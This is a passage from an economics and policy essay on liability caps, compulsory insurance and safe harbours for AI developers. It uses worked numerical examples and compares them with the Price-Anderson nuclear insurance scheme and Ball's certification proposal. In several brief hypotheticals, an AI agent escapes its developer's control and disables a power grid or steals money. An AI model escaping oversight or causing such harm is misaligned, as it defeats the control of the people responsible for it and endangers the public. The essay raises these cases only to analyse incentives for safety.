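D becomes worth buying on its own at a cap of $13 billion. At that cap, D reduces what the firm pays in a catastrophe by $3 billion, and a 0.5% chance of saving $3 billion is worth $15 million. If the firm has already bought B, the catastrophe is half as likely, so the cap has to be $16 billion before D is worth buying.

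A low cap therefore especially weakens a developer's incentive to limit the size of an accident. This matters for AI because a developer can often reduce the size of a disaster as well as its likelihood, for example by limiting what an agent can reach or preparing to switch it off. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest point out that earlier work had mostly assumed that care only made accidents less likely, and they compare four kinds of precaution.

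| What the firm can reduce | Example from the paper | Effect of a low maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chance of harm | A pilot takes more care to avoid a crash | The firm does too little, and does less as the maximum falls |
| Only the amount of harm | A neighbour makes less noise at night | The firm does nothing |
| Both, with one measure | A driver slows down | The firm does too little |
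| Both, with separate measures | A shipowner buys navigation equipment and lifeboats | The firm does nothing to limit the harm, and may do too little or too much to prevent the accident |

When a firm can affect only the amount of harm, it takes either the best level of care or none. Care doesn't help the firm if the harm would still exceed the most it can pay. The firm saves money overall only if it reduces the harm to well below that maximum, and if that is too expensive, it does best by spending nothing.

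A measure that reduces both the chance and the size of a catastrophe also loses most of its value to a firm with capped liability. Suppose the developer could release each agent to a small group of customers first, at a cost of $10 million a year, and that this would halve the chance of the catastrophe and cut the harm from $50 billion to $25 billion. Society's expected loss would fall from $250 million to $62.5 million. A firm with a $1 billion cap would save only $2.5 million, because it benefits from the lower chance but not from the smaller harm, so it would release the agent to everyone at once.

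Weak enforcement, unlike a cap, reduces a developer's expected damages by the same proportion whatever the size of the disaster. Suppose there is no cap and the developer could pay any award, but there is a 50% chance that nobody can prove its agent caused the catastrophe. Its expected damages are then half the expected harm. D would still save it $100 million a year, so it would still buy D. Courts could restore the full incentive by doubling damages in the cases victims win.

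When liability is capped, doubling damages can lead a developer to spend less on safety. With a $20 billion cap, D reduces the developer's payment from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the developer buys it. If courts award twice the harm, the developer owes $20 billion even for the smaller catastrophe, so D saves it nothing. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find more generally that punitive damages can help when a firm affects only the chance of an accident, but weaken its incentives when it can affect the amount of harm.

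### How a limit can cause too much care

A limit on what a firm can pay can sometimes lead it to spend too much on one kind of safety. Suppose B costs $30 million instead of $20 million, and the cap is $13 billion. The next table shows the total cost to the firm (safety measures plus expected damages) and to society (safety measures plus expected harm).

| Measures bought | Yearly cost to the firm | Yearly cost to society |
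|---|---|---|
| Neither | $65 million | $250 million |
| B only | $62.5 million | $155 million |
| D only | $65 million | $65 million |
| Both | $70 million | $70 million |

Society does best with D alone. Once the shutdown system is in place, the catastrophe costs $10 billion, and halving its chance saves $25 million, less than the new price of B. But the firm does best with B alone. It saves the $15 million that D would cost and accepts that a catastrophe would cost it $13 billion instead of $10 billion. Because a catastrophe costs the firm more without D, the firm will pay more to make one less likely.

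The firm therefore spends $30 million a year on containment and nothing on the shutdown system, although society would want it to buy only the shutdown system. Its choice saves it $2.5 million compared with D and costs society an extra $90 million. In this example the problem arises only at caps between $12 billion and $14 billion. At lower caps the firm buys neither measure, and at higher caps it buys D.

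*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) compares this substitution with another cause of excessive care, which T. Randolph Beard identified in 1990. Suppose a company has $100 million of assets and faces a 20% chance of an accident that would take everything it has. If it spends $10 million on safety, victims can recover only $90 million from it. In the 20% of cases where the accident still happens, the company would have lost that $10 million to the victims anyway. The safety measure therefore costs the company an expected $8 million, and the victims bear the other $2 million. This discount can lead a company to buy safety measures that cost more than they save.

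A firm that an accident would bankrupt gets a discount on safety spending, because money it has already spent can't go to victims. A wealthy firm under a legal cap gets no such discount, because its safety spending doesn't change what it owes. The discount is also tiny for rare disasters. With a 0.5% chance of an accident, a $10 million safety measure would effectively cost the bankrupt firm $9.95 million. The theory therefore allows for excessive care, but it gives little reason to expect a developer with a low cap to be too careful about catastrophes.

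### Negligence under a cap

Suppose now that courts use negligence instead of strict liability. They expect a reasonable developer to buy B at its original price of $20 million, so one that buys it owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway.

B halves the firm's expected damages under strict liability, but removes them under a negligence standard that requires B. Under negligence, the firm therefore compares the $20 million cost of B with a 0.5% chance of paying the cap, and breaks even at a cap of $4 billion, compared with $8 billion under strict liability. At a $1 billion cap it still refuses B, since ignoring the standard costs an expected $5 million a year and complying costs $20 million.

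The difference is larger for a measure that limits harm. If courts required only D, which costs $15 million, the firm would buy it at any cap above $3 billion. Under strict liability, it needed a cap of $13 billion. When courts require D, the firm benefits even if the harm stays above the cap, because complying frees it from all liability for the catastrophe.

These results match Shavell's general finding that a negligence rule gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find the same for all four kinds of precaution. They attribute it to two competing subsidies. Limited liability spares a careless firm from paying for part of the harm it causes, while a negligence rule spares a careful firm from paying for any of it.

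*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds, however, that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when money spent on care would otherwise be available for damages. A wealthy firm with a legal cap can spend on safety and still have enough to pay damages up to the cap, so Shavell's result is probably the better guide to the cases here.

A more serious weakness of negligence is that the court has to know which precautions to require. If judges have heard of containment but not of shutdown systems, a developer that buys containment (B) has no further liability for the catastrophe and no reason to buy a shutdown system (D). Under strict liability with a high enough cap, the developer would look for D on its own. Under negligence, victims also get nothing from a developer that complied, even though half the original chance of catastrophe remains.

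### What a catastrophe costs the developer's own business

Besides making a developer liable for damages, a catastrophe could drive away its customers or lead regulators to suspend its products. A liability cap limits the damages but not these other losses.

Suppose the catastrophe would also destroy $10 billion of the developer's own business. With a $1 billion cap, the developer would lose $11 billion in total, and B would reduce its expected losses by $27.5 million a year. It would therefore buy B, even though its legal liability has not changed. Under this cap, any business loss above $7 billion would be enough to make B worth buying.

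This gives the developer a reason to avoid the catastrophe, but not always to limit its size. If as many customers would leave after a $10 billion disaster as after a $50 billion one, D still saves the developer nothing. For D to be worth $15 million, the developer would have to keep at least $3 billion more business after the smaller disaster than after the larger one.

Business losses are likely to be a better substitute for liability when the people harmed are the developer's customers. A company whose coding agent keeps deleting files will lose sales to a company whose agent doesn't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews the economic research and concludes that market pressure supports care much more strongly when a product injures its buyers than when it injures strangers. People who lose electricity because of an AI agent they don't use have no business to take away from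 its developer.

Even for ordinary errors, market pressure may not be enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The businesses bear all the direct costs of the chatbot's bad advice. The provider can negotiate a higher fee for a safer model, because it is worth more to the businesses, but the provider doesn't receive the whole benefit and so may invest too little. The paper gives some reason to think that a developer would buy something like A without any liability, but because it deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, it gives no reason to think the same about B or D.

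A developer also has no financial reason to count its competitors' losses. An AI accident as notorious as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could damage every AI company's reputation. If the catastrophe cost this developer $2 billion of business and its competitors $30 billion, only the $2 billion would affect its decision. B would then save the developer $7.5 million, which is not enough to justify buying it.

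The owners may have more to lose than the firm's current assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who built a model in which bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of assets and future profits worth another $8 billion. Without a cap, a $50 billion liability would bankrupt it, and the owners would lose $10 billion. B would save them an expected $25 million a year, so they would buy it. With a $1 billion cap, the developer could pay the damages and stay in business. The owners would lose only $1 billion, and B would save them an expected $2.5 million a year. A cap can therefore weaken the incentive to prevent a catastrophe both because the firm pays victims less and because it stays in business.

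But wanting to survive can also lead a firm to neglect safety. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm takes less care if it is more likely to fail through poor profits than through an accident, because spending money on safety makes an ordinary business failure more likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this describes many AI start-ups, which lose large amounts of money and need to grow quickly to keep their investors. These companies may see falling behind a competitor next year as a much greater danger than a catastrophe that will probably never happen. The business losses in the example above would then influence safety spending less than their size suggests.

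### Riskier projects and larger scale

A firm decides what to build, how widely to sell it and how much care to take. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million of assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of harm, but the company counts only the $100 million it could lose. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk, and may also run it with too little care.

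The same analysis applies to the developer's AI agent. Suppose the agent brings the developer $50 million a year, nobody else gains from it, and catastrophe is the only risk. Even with both B and D in place, safety measures and expected harm cost society $60 million a year, so society would be better off if the agent were not sold. With a $1 billion cap, the developer sells it anyway, because it can skip both measures, expect to pay $5 million a year in damages and keep the other $45 million.

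A negligence rule doesn't solve this problem. If courts require only B and the cap is high enough to make the developer comply, the developer spends $20 million on B, owes nothing for the catastrophe and keeps $30 million, so it still sells the agent. Shavell notes that safety regulation has the same limitation, because a firm that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains.

Once a developer would owe the full cap after a catastrophe, it can grow without increasing its expected damages. Suppose selling the agent to twice as many power companies would bring in another $30 million a year and double the harm from a catastrophe to $100 billion, without making one more likely. The expected harm would rise by $250 million a year, but the developer's expected damages would stay at $5 million, so it would regard the whole $30 million as profit.

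A cap can also lead a developer to prefer a design that risks a rarer but larger harm over one with the same expected harm. One design might have a 10% yearly chance of causing $500 million of harm, and another a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $50 billion. Both cause expected harm of $50 million a year. With a $1 billion cap, the developer expects to pay $50 million a year for the first design and only $1 million for the second. It would choose the second even if that design earned it almost $49 million a year less. Economists call it risk-shifting when a firm takes a riskier course because other people bear the worst outcomes.

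One argument for a cap is that a developer doesn't capture all the benefits of its products. If the agent brought the public another $300 million a year, selling it with B and D in place would be well worth it for society. But a developer that earned $50 million from it and faced $60 million in safety costs and expected damages would refuse to sell it. A cap could reduce those expected damages enough for the developer to go ahead. However, a cap as low as $1 billion would also remove the incentive to buy B and D, so a direct subsidy for the agent might be a better way to get it sold.

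The best evidence on whether firms behave like this comes from polluters close to bankruptcy, whose owners have little left to lose from a future lawsuit. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, studied about 350 American firms that had permits limiting what they released into public waterways and that eventually declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, their rate of releasing pollutants above the permitted amounts rose by 50%. After they filed, their compliance returned to its earlier level. Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, found in preliminary work that oil and gas firms also pollute more intensively as their finances worsen.

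The model predicts this, but a firm close to bankruptcy may neglect maintenance just because it can't afford it. A developer with a liability cap could be rich and expect to stay in business for decades. The pollution studies therefore support the idea that firms take less care when they have less to lose, but they don't show how much a cap would change the behaviour of a healthy company.

*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) examines a 2008 court decision that made the creditors of some American companies financially liable for damage from particular pollutants. Bond prices fell and lenders charged more for loans. The decision also gave creditors of firms near bankruptcy a reason to press for lower emissions. If a cap on an AI developer's liability also protected its lenders, they would have no such reason to press the developer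 to prevent harm above the cap.

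## The case for a high cap with strict liability and compulsory insurance

A developer with a $1 billion cap has no financial reason to build the shutdown system in the example above and too little reason to improve containment, but one that had to pay up to $40 billion would do both. The best argument for capping AI developers' liability therefore supports a very high cap, combined with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

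### Trout's proposal

The idea comes from American nuclear law. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that frontier developers should have limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature could define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat, such as a biological weapon, or the things harmed, such as power grids. If an agent escaped its developer's control and reached a grid's control systems, but engineers stopped it after $20 million of damage, the special rules could apply because the damage could easily have been far greater. They would not apply if a chatbot promised a customer the wrong refund.

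Under Trout's version of strict liability, a developer could still argue that the person claiming damages had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit their own losses. Liability would be exclusive, so victims would claim only from the developer, even if a power company had carelessly given the agent too much access. Trout cites economic research finding that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than their customers, especially when a system acts with little supervision. The power company might still have to reimburse the developer, because, as Trout and colleagues note, the party that pays under an exclusive regime can generally try to recover money from others.

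Trout wrote the 2024 paper as an independent researcher. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) discloses that Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk. The company would probably gain from a law requiring developers to buy insurance.

### Why Trout wants both a cap and insurance

Trout argues that a liability cap need not create moral hazard, because insolvency already limits what a developer can pay. A $40 billion cap therefore doesn't weaken the incentives of a firm worth $30 billion. If the law also makes the firm carry $40 billion of insurance, victims can recover $10 billion more than they could from the same firm with no cap and no insurance. But a developer worth $100 billion could pay for the whole $50 billion catastrophe, so a $40 billion cap would save it $10 billion.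 For this reason, Trout wants the cap to be well above what developers could pay.

Second, insurers need a limit on what they could lose. Without one, Trout argues, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be prohibitive and would discourage companies from building AI systems that might bring wide public benefits. Exclusive liability also helps insurers, because if victims of a grid failure could sue the developer, the cloud provider and the power company, one insurer might have to pay under three policies for the same accident.

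Trout also expects that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would lead companies to do less with AI without making them more careful. The earlier example with repeated rounds of containment is consistent with this, since raising the cap from $40 billion to $50 billion did not lead the developer to buy another round. But $50 billion was the whole loss in that example. Suppose a different catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and that a measure costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million a year. It would reduce the expected liability of a developer with a $200 billion cap by only $100 million a year, so that developer would not buy it. A developer with a cap above $300 billion would, if it could pay that much or had insurance for it. The right cap depends on which safety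 measures are available and what they cost. Trout offers the $200 billion figure as an example, without data on how safety spending responds to liability.

The insurance requirement is partly a remedy for overconfidence. Trout suggests that the developers that most underestimate the danger may be the most successful, because they are the most willing to push ahead. This is a form of the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder at an auction has often overvalued the prize. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of the $50 billion catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and its insurer thinks it is 0.5%. The insurer sets the premium using its own estimate, so the developer has to pay for a higher risk than it believes it is taking. If better containment would lower the premium by more than it costs, the developer will buy it even if its managers think the danger is exaggerated.

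Compulsory cover also prevents adverse selection, in which mostly the riskiest firms buy insurance and premiums rise. Trout doesn't expect insurance to replace regulation, and accepts that insurers' usual tools reduce moral hazard but don't remove it.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because power companies did not want to own nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin the company. Insurers formed a pool and offered $60 million of cover per reactor, four times the most they had ever offered another industry. The government promised a further $500 million, and the law capped liability for an accident at the total of $560 million. This history comes from *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021).

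In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a second layer of cover, which reactor operators provide together. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors and the private layers came to more than $560 million, so the government's promise ended for these reactors, though it remains for small ones. The cap for large reactors has since grown with the private layers. The table shows its current size.

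| Part of the loss | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | The operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same operators, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides after the accident | No set amount |

These figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Trout and colleagues' figure of $13 billion for the second layer was correct in 2020, before an inflation adjustment.

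Operators pay into the second layer only if claims exceed the first, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year. It would therefore take them more than six years to pay the full $15 billion, although Congress can advance money to victims and recover it from the operators with interest.

Under the law, an operator gives up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims only have to prove their injury or damage, its cost, and that the radiation caused it. The operator's policy also covers anyone else who may have contributed to the accident, except the federal government. If a faulty valve causes a leak, for example, the policy covers the valve's manufacturer. This arrangement, called channelling, differs slightly from Trout's exclusive liability because it directs the cost to the operator's insurance without necessarily preventing victims from suing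 the manufacturer.

Arceneaux and colleagues report that insurers regard the cap and channelling as closely connected. Without them, every supplier would want its own nuclear policy. Insurers have limited capital, so they could offer operators less cover, and they might have to pay under many policies after a single accident.

### What the law promises above the nuclear cap

The Act doesn't guarantee that the government will pay for whatever the private layers don't cover, though summaries often describe it that way and Trout and colleagues call the government the third layer. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, if damages exceed the cap, Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it decides is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". The President must send Congress an estimate of the damage within 90 days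 of a court finding that claims may exceed the cap. But the Act doesn't set aside any money or specify where it would come from, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Congress could decide to raise it through a new tax on reactor operators.

If a nuclear accident caused $50 billion of harm to the public, insurers would pay $500 million and operators about $15.8 billion. The remaining $33.7 billion would depend on a vote in Congress. Victims could not claim on their own insurance either, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

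An accident this large is unlikely but possible. Arceneaux and colleagues collected reactor operators' own estimates of the economic damage their worst accidents could cause beyond the plant, which ranged from $6 billion to almost $57 billion. The nuclear cap is therefore lower than some estimates of the harm, though it is high compared with what most single operators could pay.

The Price-Anderson Act neither obliges taxpayers to pay a fixed amount nor guarantees victims full compensation. An AI law modelled on it would have the same gap unless the legislature filled it. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also proposes Price-Anderson as a model for insuring AI.

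### What the nuclear cap is worth to operators

An operator whose liability is capped doesn't have to insure against harm above the cap. Economists treat the premium the operator avoids as an implicit subsidy, which they have to estimate because nobody sells insurance above the cap.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated that the liability cap gave each reactor a subsidy of $60 million per year before 1982. They fitted a curve for the chance of a loss of any size, using what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. From this curve they calculated the expected loss above the cap.

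In a comment on that article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the subsidy to $6 million to $15 million.

Official estimates also vary widely. A fact sheet by the anti-nuclear group NIRS cites a 1975 GAO estimate of $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. It also cites a figure from the government's Energy Information Administration of $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry, in 1991 dollars, which would be about $28 million for each of the around 110 reactors in operation.

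The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance of accidents that have never happened in the United States. The value of a cap on AI liability is hard to estimate for the same reason. For a developer rich enough to pay for a whole $50 billion catastrophe, a $40 billion cap removes $10 billion of liability. That is worth $50 million a year if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, but only $10 million if it is 0.1%. At the higher probability, a $1 billion cap would be worth $245 million a year, about five times as much as the $40 billion cap.

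According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the Act argue that it gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers, and the nuclear industry still considers the cap essential for building new reactors. Critics reply that the Act spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. The law blog Legal Planet (2016) notes that Congress meant the Act to help a new industry in the 1950s, not to subsidize it permanently. Congress has nevertheless extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065. A cap that legislators introduced to help a young AI industry could be just as hard to remove.

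### Whether the nuclear cap affected safety

No American nuclear accident has caused enough damage to the public to exhaust the first layer of insurance. The largest claims followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led insurers to pay about $71 million, including legal costs. Trout says serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and gives insurers part of the credit.

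This record shows that a cap is compatible with good safety, but not how the cap itself affected safety. Every commercial reactor in the country operates under the Act, so there is no uncapped group for comparison. Federal regulators also oversee the plants closely, and they imposed new requirements after the September 2001 attacks and the 2011 Fukushima accident.

Nuclear operators also have a strong reason to avoid accidents apart from liability. A meltdown destroys a very expensive reactor and leaves the operator to clean up the site. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers paid for claims against the plant. An AI developer might lose much less of its own property in a catastrophe. If its agent disables a power grid, the developer may lose customers, but it still has its offices, data centres and probably its model. A cap that did little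 harm to nuclear safety could therefore do more harm to AI safety.

The nuclear scheme also ties what each company pays to its own risk less closely than Trout's proposal would. The first layer does carry a premium, which averaged about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. Insurers adjust it for the plant's operating history, but Arceneaux and colleagues report that a reactor's size and location usually affect it most.

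The much larger second layer hardly rewards safety. In 2019 operators paid $30,000 a year per reactor for it, regardless of how well they ran their plants. After an accident, the operator responsible would owe the same amount per reactor as everyone else. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million and the operators of 95 reactors share the remaining $9.5 billion, so if the company that caused the accident owns one reactor, it pays $100 million, or 1% of the harm. Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to watch one another, but each saves very little in damages by improving its own plant.

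### A fully insured $40 billion cap

Trout's proposal could give developers a stronger incentive than this, because each developer would pay a premium for its own risk. Suppose the $50 billion catastrophe has a 0.5% chance each year, as before, and the law sets a $40 billion cap and requires the developer to insure the full $40 billion. The insurer expects to pay 0.5% of that, or $200 million a year, and we assume for now that it charges exactly this much.

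Stronger containment (measure B) halves the chance of the catastrophe. The insurer's expected payout falls to $100 million, so the developer saves $100 million a year in premiums. The shutdown system (D) reduces the harm to $10 billion, which cuts the expected payout to $50 million and saves the developer $150 million. The table compares these savings with those of an uninsured firm without a cap.

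| Measure | Yearly cost | Saving to society | Saving to an uninsured firm worth $30 billion | Saving in premiums under the insured $40 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: containment | $20 million | $125 million | $75 million | $100 million |
| D: shutdown system | $15 million | $200 million | $100 million | $150 million |

The insured developer has the stronger incentive to buy either measure, even though the law limits its liability. The difference is larger for a smaller company. An uninsured firm worth $3 billion would save only $7.5 million from B and nothing from D, so it would buy neither. With compulsory insurance, it would save as much as a large company, provided it could afford the premium.

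The developer gets these savings only if the insurer notices the safety measure and lowers the premium. If the insurer can't tell good containment from bad and charges every developer $200 million, the developer saves nothing by buying B. It would have less reason to be careful than an uninsured firm, which has its own $30 billion at stake. For B to be worth its $20 million cost, the insurer has to pass on at least a fifth of the $100 million reduction in its expected payout. To give the developer as strong an incentive as the uninsured firm has, it has to pass on three-quarters.

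Trout argues that even if insurers can't judge a company's precautions, charging more to companies that are larger or sell their systems more widely would discourage excessive growth. This works if growth makes a catastrophe more likely. If selling the agent to twice as many power companies doubled the chance of the $50 billion catastrophe, the expected payout would rise by $200 million a year, and so would the premium. But if growth only makes the harm larger, as in the earlier example, the insurer still pays $40 billion and the premium doesn't change.

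### How much of the benefit comes from the cap

Most of the improvement in the table comes from the insurance. A legislature could require $40 billion of cover and leave the developer liable for anything above it. The policy would still limit the insurer's loss. After a $50 billion catastrophe, the insurer would pay $40 billion and a developer worth $30 billion could pay the other $10 billion. B would save this developer $100 million in premiums and $25 million in expected damages, which together equal the whole benefit to society.

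The need for insurance is therefore a better argument for limiting the cover that developers must buy than for limiting their liability. Other proposals separate the two. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses, but it would expand punitive damages for catastrophic risks that insurers can't cover.

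The cap adds protection for the developer's shareholders, which might persuade them to invest in projects they would otherwise avoid. This was important in 1957, when companies told Congress they would probably stay out of nuclear power without a limit on liability. It seems less important for AI at present. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, even though American law has no general cap on what AI developers could owe if their systems caused a catastrophe. Investors might be less willing to fund AI if legislators introduced strict liability without a cap.

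### Whether insurers could supply the cover

The calculation above also leaves out the cost of capital. An insurer that promises to pay $40 billion must have access to the money at any time, and the investors who put that money at risk expect a return. If they want an extra 5% a year, that would add $2 billion to the premium, ten times the expected claims, bringing it to $2.2 billion. The real charge might be lower, because the same capital can support insurance against hurricanes and other unrelated risks.

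This cost would change which measures lower the premium most. B would reduce the premium only from $2.2 billion to $2.1 billion, because the insurer would still need $40 billion available. D would reduce it to $550 million, because the insurer would need only $10 billion. Insurance could therefore give developers a particularly strong reason to limit the size of a catastrophe, the kind of prevention that low caps discourage most. The insurance could also be too expensive for smaller developers.

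Insurers probably couldn't offer $40 billion of cover today at any price. Trout and colleagues think catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity, and that larger ones would be almost uninsurable. The September 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, less than a full payout for the AI catastrophe, and many then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, according to Trout. Trout also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance, although insurers are worried there about multibillion-dollar lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

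The history of nuclear insurance gives little reason to expect cover to grow quickly. In 1957 insurers offered $60 million of cover, worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars. By 2019, after six decades with few large claims, the limit was $450 million. Today insurers provide only about 3% of the money available under the Act, and reactor operators provide the rest.

Even if AI cover reaches "the billions" by 2030, as hoped, it will therefore fall well short of what the argument needs. That forecast is also for businesses that use AI agents, and the worst risks of developers may be harder to cover. Suppose developers could buy $5 billion of cover and legislators set the cap at the same amount. B would then save a developer $12.5 million a year, less than the $20 million B costs, and D would save it nothing. If legislators lower the cap to match the available insurance, they lose most of the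 benefit of a high cap.

They could instead keep the cap at $40 billion and require developers to insure only the first $5 billion. A developer worth $30 billion could then pay for up to $35 billion of harm. B would save the developer $87.5 million a year if the insurer adjusted the premium. If the insurer ignored the measure, B would still save $75 million a year, because the developer's own money would be at risk above the first $5 billion. With full insurance, B would save the developer nothing if the insurer ignored it. Partial insurance looks safer while insurers are still learning to judge AI systems, though it does less for victims when the developer is small.

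Developers could also share the cost of the next layer, as reactor operators do. If five developers covered $35 billion, each might owe $7 billion after an accident at one of the others. A reactor operator would owe at most about $166 million per reactor, spread over several years. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the nuclear companies they examined could afford $20 million to $50 million per reactor in any one year.

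*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for losses that private insurers can't cover, and charge developers fees based on their risk. By contrast, the fee for the government's promise to cover nuclear losses has never depended on how safely an operator runs its reactor. The statute sets it at $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of the reactor's heat output.

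## The case for protection from lawsuits in return for following safety rules

Trout would give every frontier developer the same cap and rely largely on insurers to make developers careful. Other writers and legislators would protect only developers that follow safety rules, usually through a safe harbour that rules out some lawsuits altogether. They hope that this protection will encourage developers to accept audits and public disclosure, and that written rules will give courts a clear standard of care. They also argue that a developer shouldn't have to pay for crimes its users commit.

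### Ball's plan for private certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards for AI developers. Developers that chose to join one of these bodies would face a yearly audit, and in return nobody could sue them in tort (the law of wrongful injury) over harm from other people's misuse of their models.

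Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to steal $20 million from a hospital. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the developer's own agent escaped during a test and stole the same amount, the hospital could sue the developer, because no user had misused the model. The safe harbour also wouldn't cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes. It would protect a developer that had been careless in an ordinary way, but not one that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

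The private body could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its rules. If the body ignored such breaches, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. Ball hopes this would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient scheme.

Ball also suggests weaker versions. One is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Ball expects some developers would decide not to join under this version. Another would give full protection only for smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, the developer would get either the presumption or no protection.

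### Whether a developer should pay for a user's crime

Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. If a caller defrauds thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. In negligence cases, courts ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball thinks this test would give AI developers little protection, because people can use a generally intelligent system for almost anything, so almost any misuse is foreseeable.

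The comparison is weaker than it looks because an AI model might write the fraudster's script, which a phone company doesn't do. The developer also trains the model, decides which requests it should refuse and can often watch for suspicious use. Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests, and Ball says only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for the tasks on that list. If a developer can prevent a crime cheaply but carelessly fails to, there is a good economic reason to make it pay, even though the criminal is more to blame.

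Ball's criticism of the courts is more persuasive. Without agreed rules, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would decide what counts as reasonable care, and the facts of the first case would shape the standard. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few would produce a precedent for other developers to follow. Victims also have an incentive to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone used Manus to cause harm, an American victim would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however small its contribution. With certification, a developer would know the standard before releasing a model.

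Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half the money that defendants pay in tort cases, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine scheme pays victims from a dedicated fund, and Ball's plan doesn't include one, so the hospital in the example would have to recover its $20 million from the criminal, who may have spent it or be impossible to find.

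### When a developer would accept the bargain

A developer will join a voluntary scheme only if the protection is worth more to it than the rules cost. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that a user commits a crime that causes $50 billion of harm, and that certification would cost the developer $35 million a year in audits and safety measures. Suppose also that the developer has no cheaper way to reduce the risk, and that victims would always win lawsuits against an uncertified developer.

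A firm worth $30 billion would then expect to lose $150 million a year if it stayed out, so it would join. A firm worth $3 billion can't lose more than that, so it would expect to lose only $15 million a year and would stay out. Joining and staying out would cost the same for a firm worth $7 billion. The scheme would therefore attract the richest developers most strongly, though a smaller firm might still want a certificate to show its customers.

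The bargain also depends on how likely victims are to win in court without it. If victims had only a 20% chance of proving their case, the $30 billion firm would expect to lose $30 million a year and wouldn't pay $35 million for protection. Supporters of earned protection therefore need a strong threat of liability for everyone outside the scheme.

A March 2026 White House plan would weaken that threat. According to The Decoder's *White House AI plan hands Big Tech the federal preemption it lobbied*, the plan opposes state laws that hold AI developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. If Congress barred such laws, developers would receive much of Ball's safe harbour without submitting to any audits.

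### The SAFETY Act and two bills from 2025

American law already offers a similar bargain to companies that sell anti-terrorism products. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a seller can ask the Department of Homeland Security to examine whether a product is safe and effective. If the department approves the product, it decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. That amount also caps what victims can recover from the seller if the product fails in a terrorist attack.

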